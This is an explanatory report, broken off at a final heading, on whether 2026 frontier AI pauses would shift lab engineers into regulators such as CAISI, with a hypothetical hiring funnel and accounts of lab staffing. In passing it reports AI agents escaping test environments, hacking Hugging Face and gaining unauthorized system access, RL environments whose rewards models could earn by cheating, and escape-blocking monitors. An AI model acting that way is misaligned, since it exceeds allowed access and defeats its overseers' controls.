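# Whether a pause in frontier AI development would move laboratory staff into government regulators

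## What would have to happen for a pause to staff a regulator

A frontier AI pause is a temporary stop to training or developing the most capable AI models. The companies that build these models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called laboratories, or labs. Calls for a pause go back to 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking for one. They grew louder in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought in 2023 that the idea made little sense, but in September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the industry must slow down.

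Governments have few people who understand how frontier AI models work. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for an American AI regulator, reports that about 15% of Americans work in government, compared with 9% of people with a doctorate and 5% of those with a doctorate in AI. A pause seems like a chance to close that gap, since some engineers with very scarce skills would have less to do. They might join a regulator, which can impose binding duties on companies, or a testing body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which only evaluates models and gives advice.

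### Three kinds of pause

Most of what happens to the engineers depends on who stops, and on who decides when work starts again.

In a company delay, one laboratory puts off its own training. Anthropic did this in late 2026, when it moved the start of pretraining (the stage in which a model learns patterns from very large amounts of data) for its next model from November to January at the earliest, according to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026). Rivals kept training. When that happens, idled staff (employees whose usual work a pause has stopped, whether or not they are still paid) can take the same job at a competitor, so their employer has good reason to keep them paid and busy. Competition also makes companies hesitate to stop alone. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, everyone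 may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but any lab that slows by itself risks losing the race.

In a joint stop, all the leading companies halt at once by agreement. Staff could not then move to a leading laboratory that was still training, which is the most obvious alternative to joining a regulator. They could still go to start-ups, chip makers or any laboratory outside the agreement, perhaps in another country. Employers would also still have a reason to keep their staff, because each would expect to restart at about the same time as its competitors and would fall behind if it had let its team go. The companies could not arrange a joint stop quickly, either. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, and NDTV Profit reports that he suggested limited exemptions from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

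In a legal halt, a government orders the stop and the companies no longer control when it ends. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves*, objected that even a voluntary pause could become open-ended. He asked what proof would be enough to let work resume, and warned that politicians could extend the delay indefinitely. For a government recruiter, though, an open-ended halt is the most promising case, because a company will find it hard to keep paying thousands of expensive people with no end date. The government's need for experts is also greatest in this case, since somebody has to decide what proof is enough. But it needs them from the first day, to check that the companies have really stopped, and nobody will have left the companies by then.

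Much of what people proposed in 2026 fits none of these descriptions. Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In that second essay, Anthropic offered to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Researchers are not going to look for other jobs because of a two-week wait. Olle Häggström, who wants a full stop, compared the offer in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

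### The talent claim

The argument that a pause would supply regulators with skilled people can be reconstructed simply. Regulators are short of experts and a pause would leave experts idle, so some would move to regulators. None of the advocates or critics quoted here makes this argument outright, though others may have.

The closest thing to the talent claim is the statement "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the option of one. The think tank IFP read the letter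 as a call for the government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research. That capacity has to include people, but the signatories want the government to build it first to make a pause possible, whereas the talent claim is that a pause would come first and help build it.

Amodei's own account of what the time is for points away from government altogether. He thinks the right test of any slowdown is what one would do with the extra time, and NDTV Profit lists his four answers:

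- operational excellence, which covers weaknesses in monitoring, data handling and the closed environments where companies test models;
- alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend;
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model;
- testing and evaluation.

Nearly all of this would fall to the engineers whose usual work a pause would stop, and they would do it for their current employer. Teknofilo's *Anthropic retrasa el entrenamiento de su próxima IA para mejorar su seguridad* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to security and oversight during its delay, while smaller experiments continued. If companies use a pause as Amodei recommends, there may be very few idle staff to hire.

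He does mention a public benefit, more time for society to deliberate on how it uses the technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues more fully that a slower pace helps political institutions keep up, because technology can speed up while they keep to their rigid schedules. That is a reason to give officials more time, but it leaves open whether a pause would also bring them more staff.

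Cowen, on the other side, predicted that a slowdown "could induce a talent drain from some of America's most innovative companies". In that sentence, he does not say where the staff would go. If some joined a regulator, the loss he feared would be the gain described in the talent claim, but regulators would gain no one if they all went to start-ups or foreign competitors. Both arguments require engineers to leave paused companies, so evidence that employers hold on to their staff would count against both.

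### From idle engineers to hires

For a pause to produce one government hire, several things must happen in a row, and people drop out at each step. The chain is a product:

hires = technical staff in paused laboratories × share idled × share who leave × share of leavers who choose government × share eligible × share whose hiring finishes before the pause ends

"Eligible" means meeting whatever rules a government sets, such as citizenship or the ability to get a security clearance (official approval to see classified information). The last factor matters because the old job becomes attractive again once training resumes, and a candidate still waiting for paperwork may well go back to it.

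The numbers below are invented to show how the chain works. The two cases differ only in the share of staff who leave and the share of leavers who choose government.

| Step | Low case | People left | High case | People left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff in paused laboratories | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Share idled | 0.4 | 2,000 | 0.4 | 2,000 |
| Share who leave | 0.05 | 100 | 0.2 | 400 |
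| Share of leavers who choose government | 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 | 80 |
| Share eligible | 0.7 | 7 | 0.7 | 56 |
| Share whose hiring finishes in time | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 28 |

The low case gives between three and four hires, which is close to nothing. The high case gives 28, which would expand a regulator with a hundred technical staff by more than a quarter, and a smaller one by more. Yet even in that case, four in five idled employees stay at their company and only 1.4% of all idled employees end up in government. A report that "very few left" would therefore not refute the talent claim. With the other factors fixed at these values, the number of hires is 700 × share who leave × share of leavers who choose government. Ten hires would require one idled employee in seventy to leave and choose government.

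The invented shares for choosing government can be roughly compared with the 5% of AI doctorates who work there. By that comparison, 0.1 is optimistic and 0.2 very optimistic, although people leaving a paused laboratory may not resemble AI doctorates in general. *Certified Safe* cites a 2020 report by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, on why so few choose government. AI doctorates ranked it below both academia and industry for growth opportunities, for colleagues and professional culture, and for the ability to pursue their research interests. A pause would change the last of these, because a company that has stopped training large models can't offer the research its staff came for. It would do little about the other two, and it wouldn't affect pay as long as the company kept paying its staff.

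The factors also move together, so the kind of pause matters a great deal. A six-week delay at one company leaves rivals hiring and gives a government almost no time to finish an appointment, which lowers both the share of staff choosing government and the share hired in time. A long legal halt would probably raise most of the factors at once. Because the factors are multiplied, a single one near zero keeps the total near zero. If hiring takes longer than the pause lasts, for example, it makes little difference how many engineers are willing to move.

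The formula overstates the effect of a pause in one respect, because it counts everyone who moves during the pause, including those who would have joined a government anyway.

### How many experts a regulator needs

Whether four hires are a failure or a success depends on how many experts the work requires. *Certified Safe* addresses this question for approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator has judged from experiments that it is safe. The paper takes as its model how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs.

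The argument that a regulator would need only a few experts is mainly that others could do much of the work. A regulator could have the more trusted developers run automated tests themselves, so that only senior supervisors, especially those who decide on approvals, would need rare expertise. It could hire academics as consultants on particular projects. Training a frontier model is so expensive that few approvals would probably be under way at any one time. The regulator would also accumulate confidential results from earlier approvals, which no single company has. *Certified Safe* adds that the government was already recruiting under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but the government has since rescinded that order, so this no longer supports the argument.

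The point about few approvals is also less convincing now. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers update their models almost weekly, which makes it hard to define the model being approved. His proposal would cut the government's workload further. Private bodies would certify developers who opt in, the government would authorise and oversee the certifiers, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Amodei's scheme, in which each company would give outside evaluators such as the testing organisation METR the same access as employees, would have a similar effect. He cites a precedent in banking, though the supervisors who sit inside banks work for the regulator.

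A regulator without its own experts cannot check what others tell it. *Certified Safe* also makes this argument, noting that the FAA's certification service employs over 1,400 engineers, scientists, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists. It is hard to imagine an agency without serious technical skill replicating and verifying experiments on complex models in such a fast-moving field. The FAA oversees a far larger industry, so 1,400 is a poor staffing target for an AI regulator, but the regulator would need experts to verify what it is told whatever the right number is.

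Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's risk reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asked who would audit such reports, and doubted that anyone could specify one that a determined company would find hard to game. He also wrote that the laboratories had given evaluators less than the full employee-like access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If he is right, the outside evaluators on whom a thinly staffed regulator would rely do not see everything, and the regulator would struggle to tell what they had missed.

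*Certified Safe* leaves the matter unresolved, saying that the talent problem may be manageable but that industry still dominates the supply. The two sides are partly talking about different work. Outsiders can run most of the tests, but it is harder to hand over the job of deciding whether a test measured the right thing or whether a company has left something out. A handful of people who have trained frontier models themselves might be enough for that job. If so, even the low case is worth something, provided the three or four are senior. But a large outside testing industry would recruit from the same small group of people leaving the labs, and could probably offer them better pay and a quicker start than a government can.

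## What Anthropic and OpenAI did with their staff during the 2026 pauses

OpenAI stopped part of its work in the summer of 2026 and again in September. Anthropic halted some training in the summer, and in November it postponed pretraining its next model. These were all company delays, the kind of pause least likely to move staff into government, so even if nobody moved, a long halt required by law might still lead some to do so. The delays do provide early evidence of how a laboratory treats engineers whose usual work has stopped.

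### OpenAI's two stops

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run paused for longer, restarting it on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs a few days later.

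OpenAI gave no figures for the staff involved, but it wrote that the new security standards required "substantial engineering work" and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Engineers had to isolate jobs that run code written by models, cut the riskier ones off from the internet and remove shared services that an attacker might exploit. They also had to extend monitoring to all reinforcement learning with tools on the more capable models. Many jobs stayed paused until someone had moved them into the new environment. That work needs people who know the training system well, probably the engineers who normally use it.

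*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), Time's report on the August pause, described OpenAI as having "shifted resources towards safety". Those resources could be computing power as well as staff. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored, which is itself a large shift of resources. OpenAI probably moved staff to safety work in August, but the evidence is thinner than it is for Anthropic.

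OpenAI's September pause was wider and shorter. After a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, OpenAI suspended both reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Suspending internal use probably affected more employees than suspending training did, because employees who don't train models may still rely on them in their work.

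During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, including one in Brotli, a common data compression tool, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. OpenAI patched what it could and told the outside maintainers about the rest. The agents did much of the searching, and OpenAI had written in August that it expected models to drive most security work soon. If that happens, idled engineers may have less to do in a future pause than they did in 2026, and their employer may have less reason to keep them all.

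### Anthropic's summer halt and the 150 engineers

On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during testing, and on 4 August UK AISI reported another. Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where models practise tasks, for several weeks. Meanwhile its staff built a monitor that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person. By the end of August most reinforcement learning was running again, but some risky environments remained paused pending manual review.

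Anthropic began a large reassignment of staff in early April, before the summer pause, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that around 150 product engineers moved to the security, reliability and privacy teams, and that pretraining researchers took on safeguard and security work. It mentions these moves alongside the pauses, which could give the impression that the summer pause had freed these people. The security team had decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, and its campaign took priority over other work, including research where necessary. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before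 it could return to its old job, and most had done so by early summer, before the July incidents came to light.

The 150 engineers are poor evidence about what a pause does to staff, because Anthropic took them off product work when it needed them elsewhere. They also built products, while the scarcest skill for a regulator is experience training frontier models. The episode does show that Anthropic can move a group of that size between departments and back in about three months without anyone changing employer.

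A freeze that Anthropic imposed in the same month is a better guide to what people do when training stops. For roughly a month, the company allowed no changes to its reinforcement learning environments. It had been producing environments faster than its automated checks could vet them, and a person had to decide whether each alarm was real. During the freeze, Anthropic asked the staff who owned the environments to test and repair them, while other teams rebuilt the underlying system. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use, for problems ranging from broken tasks to rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

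The people whose projects had stopped had plenty of other work, because a fast-moving laboratory builds up a backlog of checks and repairs. Some of that backlog remained in August, when Anthropic was still tightening its rules for dismissing alarms as false after finding that reviewers had sometimes dismissed real ones.

### The delay to January

Anthropic said more about its staff during its latest delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November, than any company did during the other pauses. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had by then moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models). Anthropic was still moving another 100 or more, including some senior technical leaders, the people a regulator would most like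 to hire.

The delay was to last at least six weeks, and UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reported that Anthropic might extend it if the safety work had not produced proper results by January. Some of the remaining staff kept doing their usual work, as smaller experiments were still running.

If "dozens" means roughly 50, the labs moved about 150 staff in the autumn. Applying the chain of factors from the previous section, with the invented shares of the low case, gives 150 × 0.00175, or about a quarter of one hire. The high case gives 150 × 0.014, or about two hires. Either number would be negligible for a government, even before accounting for the new and urgent work these people had.

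The delay may not have left anyone idle. StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement to the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and a commenter called Archimedes asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that a false claim made so publicly would probably bring out a whistleblower. Moving more than 100 people, some of them team leaders, would also be a disruptive way to disguise a normal gap between models. But Archimedes' question matters for recruitment too, since pretraining teams may have slack periods that outsiders never hear about, and such periods are not known to have led many staff to join government.

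Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported furloughs, layoffs, unpaid leave or loans of staff to a government in its accounts of the pauses. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Nolan, Mathur and Lotz, 2026) doesn't report any either. A loan of one engineer could have gone unreported, but a furlough of several hundred people would almost certainly have made the news, because reporters watch these companies closely.

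### Why a laboratory keeps paying

The simplest reason the companies kept their staff is that the pauses were short, lasting 11 days, two weeks, several weeks and, in the longest case, at least six weeks. Dismissing engineers for that long makes no sense if the company will need them again the following month. The staff also had work to do during the pauses, and a large employer can keep even idle staff for a few weeks.

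Outsiders also learned about the pauses late. OpenAI's 18 August announcement described its two-week stop in the past tense. Anthropic disclosed its summer halt after most of the training had resumed. OpenAI restarted on 1 October but did not make this public until 23 October, so anyone trying to recruit its idled researchers during those three weeks would have been approaching people who were already back at work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, complained to Nolan about "ad hoc decisions to slow down" and asked for predictable, verifiable pacing across the industry. He was concerned with safety, but unannounced pauses also make it hard for recruiters to plan a hiring campaign.

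Nobody could be sure in advance how long a pause would last. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means giving laboratories enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic's exit criteria and its option to extend the January date both follow this logic. A pause that employees expect to last six weeks may last twelve, which might lead a few of them to look elsewhere. But the uncertainty also gives the employer a reason to keep its teams together, since work could resume at any point after the criteria are met.

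Competition was another reason to keep staff. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead, and losing a team that would take months to replace would use up the rest. Not all rivals were slowing down. PYMNTS headlined its article on the August pause *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. An engineer whom OpenAI let go that week could have taken what they knew to Meta.

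OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to a joint pause in August 2026, when both had some reinforcement learning on hold. The pauses overlapped only partly and without planning, and both companies continued other kinds of training. The overlap is unlikely to have prevented staff from moving to a competitor.

Secrecy is another reason for a company to keep its staff during a pause. While Anthropic delayed pretraining, it set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and planned to move more research into similar environments, to protect what Mathur called its algorithmic secrets. But engineers remember what they have worked on, and keeping them on the payroll is the cheapest way to keep that knowledge in the company. The need for secrecy also makes lending them out less attractive, even to a government that promises confidentiality.

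Dismissing staff during a safety pause would also make a laboratory's later hiring harder, if reputation matters as much in recruitment as Amodei's account suggests. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates since its founding and that many joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down which practice won them over, and says rivals then become much more interested in it. Dismissals would also teach employees that they could lose their jobs by supporting a pause, and fewer would support the next one. Oil companies also kept their crews during the 2010 drilling moratorium, although safety reputation mattered much less to recruitment in their industry.

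Longer waits would not necessarily change this. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can contribute to research on its successors. Such a wait would restrict only what staff may do with that model. In Anthropic's 14-day version, staff can still use the model for security, alignment and safety work once the company has cleared it for internal use, so researchers who want to work with the newest model have a reason to switch to safety projects.

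### Shares, the flotation and non-competes

Laboratories pay staff partly in shares that vest, meaning that employees come to own them gradually by staying. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said in Axios' *Scoop* that the company's staff must stay six months before any shares vest. He left after four months, and so gave up all the shares Anthropic had granted him.

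In a hypothetical case, a researcher deciding whether to stay at a lab through a pause has a share grant worth $4.8 million. It vests evenly over four years, or $100,000 a month, but anyone who leaves in the first six months gets nothing. If the researcher left after four months, they would lose $400,000, whereas staying two more months would give them $600,000. After six months, they would lose only the shares still to come by leaving. Even then, staying through a six-week delay would earn them about $150,000 in shares on top of salary, and a government can't offer shares.

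Employees probably had more reason than usual to stay in the summer and early autumn of 2026, because they could see a flotation coming. Exame's *Sam Altman diz a funcionários que a OpenAI está aberta a desacelerar* (2026) reported in September that both companies had confidentially filed to go public that year. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest flotation on record, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Amodei announced the pretraining delay 11 days later.

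Going public might make a laboratory's staff more willing to leave by making them rich. Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so before November many employees were wealthy only on paper. Once they can sell, the gap between a laboratory salary and a government one matters much less to them. People normally keep vested shares when they leave, so those shares no longer tie them to the company.

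The effect depends on how long someone has worked there. An early employee whose grants have mostly vested has little left to wait for. A recent recruit would forfeit most of their grant by leaving, and would lose more if the share price rose. A flotation therefore frees long-serving staff to leave first, which could suit a regulator that needs only a few senior people.

The timing is less favorable for a regulator. Companies that go public usually bar staff from selling shares during a lock-up, which often lasts about six months, though some companies release shares in stages. If Anthropic's lock-up runs for 180 days, its employees can first sell in mid-May 2027, more than four months after pretraining is due to restart. Any wave of newly rich employees leaving would then come when training is back at full speed, and the pause would not be the cause. They could also retire, or start or fund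 a company, instead of joining a regulator.

Press reports in 2025 described paid non-compete periods at Google DeepMind, which is based in London. During these periods, departing staff draw their pay but may not work for a competitor. California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, does not enforce most such clauses. A paid non-compete could in theory help a regulator hire an expert, who would be out of the industry for months but still have an income. The contract would determine whether the expert may work for a government during that time, and a regulator might hesitate to employ someone still paid by a company it oversees.

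### Where people who left have gone

Coxon is the best-known leaver of the year. Fortune's headline for an Associated Press story, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), said he had spent three years at Anthropic, but the story said he had spent three years doing research at Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Coxon told Axios he had spent four months at Anthropic, which would leave a little over two and a half years at OpenAI. His figure is consistent with the story, and the headline is wrong. The error matters because an employee with three years at Anthropic would have kept a large block of its shares. Coxon kept only his OpenAI shares, which gave him some financial cushion, but he told Axios he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

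Coxon left Anthropic over the speed of AI development. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that companies under pressure to race would cut corners. Two employees publicly agreed with him while still working there. A pause eases the pressure to race, at least for a while, so people like Coxon, who worry most about the technology and might be most inclined to work on controlling it, have less reason to leave during one. A pause may therefore encourage this group to stay, contrary to the talent claim's assumption that it pushes people out.

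Other departures came from the safety side of OpenAI. In August Axios listed four people who had recently gone:

- Chloé Bakalar, head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year;
- Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems;
- Joshua Achiam, chief futurist and former head of mission alignment;
- Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led AI safety teams.

The list gives their old jobs but not their new ones. It came out the day after OpenAI announced its first pause, so these people had probably decided to leave before they could know how the pause would go. Exame added two more researchers, who had recently left Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They made their worries public on 10 September and asked companies to be more open.

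Adler, one of the leavers whose next step is known, co-founded a non-profit, Guidelight AI Standards. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2021 to start a competitor. The next section covers Collin Burns, whose case involves a laboratory researcher and a US government testing centre. Independent evaluators are another option, and two of them, METR and Redwood Research, investigated OpenAI's incidents. The pauses gave them more work. Anthropic said it would ask METR for an independent review, and in October METR and Redwood published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring. People who want to check laboratories without becoming officials can compete for posts at these organisations similar to those a regulator would offer.

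The named cases probably overstate how many people leave over safety and understate how many go to competitors. Journalists name those who speak out, hold senior titles or accuse their employer, and seldom write about an engineer who moves quietly to another laboratory for better pay. The named cases could also miss moves into government, particularly into security agencies, which rarely publicise their recruits. Calculating rates would require a count of everyone who left and where they went, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave when it described its pauses.

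Surveys could fill part of the gap, but existing ones mostly ask about beliefs. The 2020 ranking of employers by AI doctorates, which *Certified Safe* cites, predates both today's laboratory pay and the pauses. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 73% expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI-enabled biological weapons. The paper notes that many researchers with such worries continue their work anyway. It suggests asking laboratory staff the more practical question of whether they would sign a pledge to stop working on more capable AI for a set number of months if enough colleagues at every other frontier laboratory signed too.

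The proposal has no results yet. It lists a holiday, a sabbatical, unpaid leave, a walkout, and coming in but working only on safety as ways staff might step away, but not a spell in government. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is also little evidence of willingness to move. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and Nolan reported that both companies endorsed it within hours, so signing it carried very little risk for an employee.

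Visa rules may keep even a willing researcher from leaving. According to an estimate in the same proposal, about two thirds of top AI talent in the United States was educated in another country, though some of those people have since become citizens or permanent residents. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for skilled foreign workers, has 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing their job. A researcher who resigned at the start of a six-week delay would have used 42 of those days by the time training resumed.

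## Hiring laboratory researchers into the US government's AI testing centre

A researcher who left Anthropic or OpenAI during a pause and wanted to work on frontier models for the US government would probably apply to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small office in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and again in autumn 2026. Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is best known for its work on measurement.

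### A small centre that cannot compel anyone

CAISI tests American and foreign AI models for abilities that matter to national security, such as hacking or helping with biological weapons. American laboratories submit their models under voluntary agreements. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that no laboratory or federal agency has any legal duty to listen to the centre, so it is a testing body rather than a regulator.

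In June 2026 the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos, for nearly three weeks on national security grounds, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. CAISSI seems to have tested one of them days earlier, and its director received a briefing on that model's capabilities. But Transformer describes the decision as the result of a contest between people the president listens to, in which the centre's evaluations counted for little. An engineer who joined CAISSI that spring to influence the laboratories would have had almost no say in the decision, despite having seen the model.

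Transformer reports that many observers think the centre has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, and names Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, who once led alignment work on models at OpenAI. Christiano did not move there directly from OpenAI, though. He left in 2021, founded a research non-profit and joined the government in 2024, when no laboratory had paused.

The centre's budget limits how many others could follow him. Congress gave it $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million, because CAISI is also spending a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund over two years. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) puts the centre's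 budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer puts the British institute's budget at almost six times CAISI's. The ratios differ because ABC News uses the $10 million figure and Transformer uses the $15 million one. Both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, but gives no head count for either. CAISI's budget allows a rough estimate of its staff numbers. CAISI's top advertised salary in 2026 was $197,200. If everyone earned that and benefits added an assumed 30%, each person would cost about $256,000 a year. A $10 million budget would then pay for at most 39 people, with nothing left for computing.

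At that price, the 28 hires in the hypothetical high case for a pause would cost $7.2 million a year, nearly three quarters of the centre's annual appropriation. Even if a pause produced that many willing and eligible engineers, CAISSI could not afford them without new money from Congress. The three or four hires in the low case would cost about $0.8 million to $1 million a year.

A bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, would write the centre into law and provide $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks the right figure is closer to $100 million. FedScoop reports that he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because, he said, nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Transformer attributes the bill's lower figure to a House rule that kept the committee from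 exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the appropriators. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million the centre could do roughly what it does now but "a little bit better, and a little bit more".

Obernolte's larger draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million for CAISI. It would also have CAISI license the private bodies that audit laboratories, which would bring the centre much closer to being a regulator. But the draft would override some state AI laws, which most Democrats would not accept. A law authorising $20 million or $100 million would not by itself fund CAISI, because Congress appropriates money separately.

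Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed at a House hearing in July that the centre could use more. He said that the experts it needs could easily earn more in the private sector, and that he wanted an organisation able to recruit talented people "to come for tours of duty", meaning limited spells in government by people who expect to return to other work. That might suit an engineer whose laboratory has stopped training models, if the government could arrange it quickly enough.

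### One engineer and one job notice

Suppose an engineer has trained models at Anthropic for 18 months when their team stops pretraining on 30 November 2026, and wants to spend the next year or two at CAISI.

The centre must first have a vacancy. In 2026 it advertised for a "member of technical staff" on its Frontier Assessment team, which tests models and tracks AI progress in other countries. Applications were open from 3 to 23 February, according to FreshGovJobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), a commercial copy of the federal notice. An earlier opening for an AI research scientist ran from 4 to 29 December 2025, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. People could also submit a form to express interest, but NIST did not treat it as an application. A laboratory engineer would need the pause to coincide with a vacancy, or a manager ready to open one at short notice.

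Laboratory researchers would easily meet the qualifications. Under the notice on USAJOBS, the federal government's jobs site, applicants qualify only through experience, not a degree. The lower of the two grades requires a year of fairly senior work involving machine learning or software engineering. Applicants for the higher grade must also have designed research methods or technical infrastructure and led teams, which anyone who has run part of a frontier training effort can show.

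The paperwork is less familiar to laboratory engineers. Applicants must demonstrate four general competencies, one of which is customer service. Reviewers ignore everything after the second page of a résumé and give no credit for a job unless it lists dates and weekly hours. The four essay questions are optional and unscored, and applicants must certify that they answered without help from a language model.

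CAISSI advertised the post under direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip parts of the normal competitive process where candidates are scarce. NIST's personnel office doesn't score or rank the applicants, and military veterans don't get their usual preference. The hiring manager receives every application that meets the minimum requirements and may share applications with other NIST teams. This removes a slow stage and the risk that a scoring system built for ordinary IT jobs would rank a frontier researcher below someone who is better at completing federal applications. But direct-hire authority doesn't change the rules on background checks, conflicts of interest or pay.

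Pay for the February post ran from $121,785 to $197,200. The top figure is the legal ceiling, because federal law generally caps such salaries, including the supplement for expensive cities, at a fixed level of the pay scale for senior officials. The research scientist post from the previous December had a maximum of $195,200, the ceiling for 2025. A manager couldn't exceed the ceiling to hire the engineer. Agencies may pay recruitment bonuses, but a second cap limits most employees' total pay to roughly $250,000 a year. In the hypothetical share grant described earlier, $100,000 of shares vested every month, so two months of vesting would exceed a year's salary at the top of CAISI's range.

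NIST offered the December post in San Francisco as well as Washington, so an engineer in California might not have to move to take it.

If chosen, the engineer must pass a drug test and, within 30 days of starting, file a confidential list of their financial interests. The first year may be a trial period, after which the job ends by default unless an official certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest". Applicants will remember that the government dismissed large numbers of staff who were still on probation in 2025. The appointment also has an end date, though the centre can extend it to a total of up to four years without advertising the job again.

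CAISSI's cyber team has a much stricter requirement. Its USAJOBS notice requires applicants to hold a current Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI) clearance before they apply. SCI is mostly intelligence that the government restricts further. Individuals can't request a clearance on their own, because an employer with classified work has to sponsor it. The post therefore suits people who recently worked in intelligence, the military or defence contracting, and very few engineers who train models at a laboratory will qualify. Applicants also need a bachelor's degree with enough computer science or mathematics, and those with foreign degrees must have them formally assessed. Someone well qualified for Frontier Assessment could therefore fail both the clearance and degree requirements for the cyber team.

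### Federal hiring times against the length of a pause

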